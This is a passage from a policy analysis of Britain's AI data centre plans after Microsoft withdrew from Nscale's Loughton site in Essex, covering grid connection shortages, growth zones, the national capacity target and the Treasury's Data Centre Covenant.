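| Blyth campus | Northumberland | Planning permission for ten data centres | DSIT treated it as available |
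| Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone | Central Scotland | £300m investment announced in August 2026 | Disputed |
| Elsham Tech Park | North Lincolnshire | Planning permission granted in March 2026 | Unclear; up to 1,000MW planned |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol | Running | In use |
| New national supercomputer | Edinburgh | Up to £750m of public money committed | Unclear |

Microsoft's own sites are the best evidence that it is still investing in Britain after leaving Loughton. It describes its buildings at Acton and Newport as nearly complete, and it would be unlikely to finish them without a firm date for power. They are part of its $30bn British programme, half of which is capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure and half operating costs, including training. Microsoft listed Loughton as something the programme would deliver. It is unclear whether it will now spend the money meant for Loughton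 elsewhere in the country, which would keep the investment in Britain.

The largest project by far is Elsham, on a former RAF airfield. The Royal Geographical Society gives its planned capacity as up to 1,000MW, twenty times that of Loughton's first stage, so building only a tenth of it would replace that stage twice over. Elsham has planning permission, but so does Loughton, and permission does not guarantee an electricity supply.

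The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced the £300 million and a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell, and said the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs. The zone's main data centre project appears to be the £8.2bn Scottish development whose power plans the Guardian challenged in July. If so, the new investment is less than 4% of the advertised total. The doubts about the development's electricity are a reason to be cautious about the rest.

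The public supercomputers do not depend on Nscale or Microsoft, and ministers can decide whether to continue them. The loss of Loughton changes little for universities, because Isambard-AI already gives British researchers computing that they would otherwise have had to rent there. British companies and public bodies that wanted large amounts of AI computing in the UK lose more, because Microsoft had planned to offer it to them through Azure.

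### The case that Britain loses little

The arithmetic above supports the view that the loss is unimportant. Developers often abandon projects, and a national plan that depended on one 50MW site would have been a poor one. The government put no money into Loughton, so taxpayers have lost nothing directly. Most of the investment would have been spent on imported chips.

The UK Government also never meant to supply all of Britain's AI computing at home. It accepted in its rules for growth zones that "certain AI workloads can and will be serviced offshore", in cooperation with the United States, the European Union and other allies. A British company that uses an AI model to summarise documents usually does not mind whether the chips are in Essex or Portugal. For such customers, Microsoft's larger orders from Nscale abroad may be a good replacement.

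This argument works well for Loughton on its own, but less well for the national target, which needs many sites of the same kind. If the five growth zones reach only their minimum sizes by 2030 (500MW for four of them and 1GW for the fifth), they will supply 3GW. Added to today's 2GW, that makes 5GW. Private builders outside the zones would have to supply the remaining 1GW, which is as much as twenty Loughtons or the whole of Elsham.

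Even 5GW is optimistic, because it assumes that every zone fills its capacity on time and that all of today's data centres count towards the target. The Treasury now describes the target as 6GW of "AI data centre capacity", which many older buildings could not provide. The government's plans could survive the loss of Loughton, but not of most private projects like it.

It matters whether Loughton failed for its own reasons or because of a problem that will stop other sites too. The Next Web took the second view in July, before Microsoft left: "Nscale's problem is not really Nscale's. It is Britain's" (quoted in Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays*, 2026).

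### How many sites share Loughton's power problem

Very few of the projects in the table lose anything directly from the shortage. Nscale described it as London-wide, and only Acton and Waltham Cross are in or beside London. The five growth zones are in Oxfordshire, Wales, the North East and Scotland, and Elsham is in North Lincolnshire, so a full substation in north-east London does not delay any of them.

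The two sites near London are also among the most advanced. Google's is about six miles from Langston Road, and Microsoft's is in west London, where the Greater London Authority has reported the worst power shortages. Their progress shows that a shortage in London need not stop a project that joined the queue for a grid connection early enough. It does not prove that Loughton could have had power sooner, because both companies may have secured their connections years earlier, before the spare capacity ran out.

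The shortage matters more for the next group of commercial sites. About 70% of today's capacity is within 20 miles of London, because operators want to be near their customers and other data centres. Developers who want to keep building there will face the same problem as Nscale, and some already do. *AI data centres could undermine UK's emissions goals* (Mortimer and Goldberg, 2026) reports that the BBC programme *File on 4 Investigates* found four planned data centres whose developers were considering gas power, three of them in the south of England.

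Sites elsewhere do not need London's transformers, but they still need new substations and lines. Only 11GW of new demand is due to connect across the country before 2030. If data centres get the same share of that as they have of the queue, about 58%, they will have about 6.4GW of connections in time. The grid could therefore still support the government's 4GW target, but about five-eighths of that data centre capacity would have to be built and working. That would be a remarkably high rate, given how many projects in the queue are speculative. The network companies would also have to keep to their dates, which they did not manage at Loughton.

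The Next Web was right that slow grid connections are a national problem, but it went too far in clearing Nscale of blame, because the company's construction was also late. Other developers can avoid slow connections by choosing sites with spare power, which the growth zones are meant to provide. This may not be enough, because OpenAI had such a site available for Stargate UK and still did not sign.

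### How politicians and the industry responded

Chen reported that ministers did not change course after Microsoft left, and that the growth minister still called data centres essential in November. Andy Burnham had already refused in September to support a pause on new data centres, according to *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026). The article also described a Verdant report that found data centres would create only a quarter of the jobs projected by techUK, the industry's trade body.

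The change most relevant to Loughton came on 28 October, with the Budget and HM Treasury's Data Centre Covenant. It will let some data centres generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection, as Nscale had been considering in Essex. Loughton was probably not the cause, because officials could hardly have drawn up the whole package in the ten days after the Telegraph's report. But the delay had been public since July, and ministers may have had cases like it in mind.

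Toby Perkins, the Labour MP who chairs the Environmental Audit Committee, told the BBC that a substantial increase in the use of natural gas "can't be the future". He said the government should not let developers power their sites however they liked. The four data centres in the BBC's investigation would together emit more carbon dioxide than Manchester, Liverpool and Southampton combined. The government replied that data centres were essential to the economy and that the Covenant set clear expectations for developers.

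Perkins's objection exposes a conflict in the policy. If ministers allow gas, sites can open several years sooner, but this undermines their climate targets. Without gas, projects in Loughton's position have to wait for the grid or go abroad. The Covenant tries to resolve this by reserving on-site generation for "exceptionally strategic" sites, so the effect depends on how many projects officials put in that category.

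On 1 July, two weeks before the press reported Loughton's grid delay, the Environmental Audit Committee questioned the Tony Blair Institute, the operator VIRTUS and an economic research centre for its inquiry, *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026).

The opposition attacked the Starmer government's AI plans in April, when one of its politicians called OpenAI's pause a "wake-up call", according to Semafor. Burnham's government can say that it inherited both Stargate UK and Loughton, although it has kept the target they were meant to help meet.

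Campaigners have focused on how ministers make the policy. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published the day before the Budget, criticised the government for pressing ahead with growth zones without a national public consultation. EuropeanPowell reported that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers who hear mainly from developers are less likely to hear doubts about whether a project has land, power or a customer, though some imbalance is natural because companies have to build and pay for the sites.

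Some companies see the shortage as a business opportunity. Three days after the Microsoft news, the energy company Fuse announced that it was moving into AI data centres. *Fuse takes on UK AI power crisis* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the company is betting that control over its electricity supply will let it build faster than its rivals. That could work where Fuse can generate power at or beside a data centre. Controlling the supply would not have solved Loughton's problem by itself, because an energy supplier still needs the network companies' cables and transformers to reach a distant customer.

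Ministers also published the draft planning statement for data centres on the day of the Budget, but it does little for Nscale, which already has permission to build. The measures on power could help more, but to qualify Nscale would have to meet the Covenant's tests, which include agreeing a plan with local people for investment in the area and, where practical, piping waste heat to nearby buildings. Nscale should easily meet the limit on wasted electricity, since a new liquid-cooled building in Essex ought to need well under the 30% overhead that the Covenant allows. Local support will be harder to win after the town council's objections and the residents' petition.
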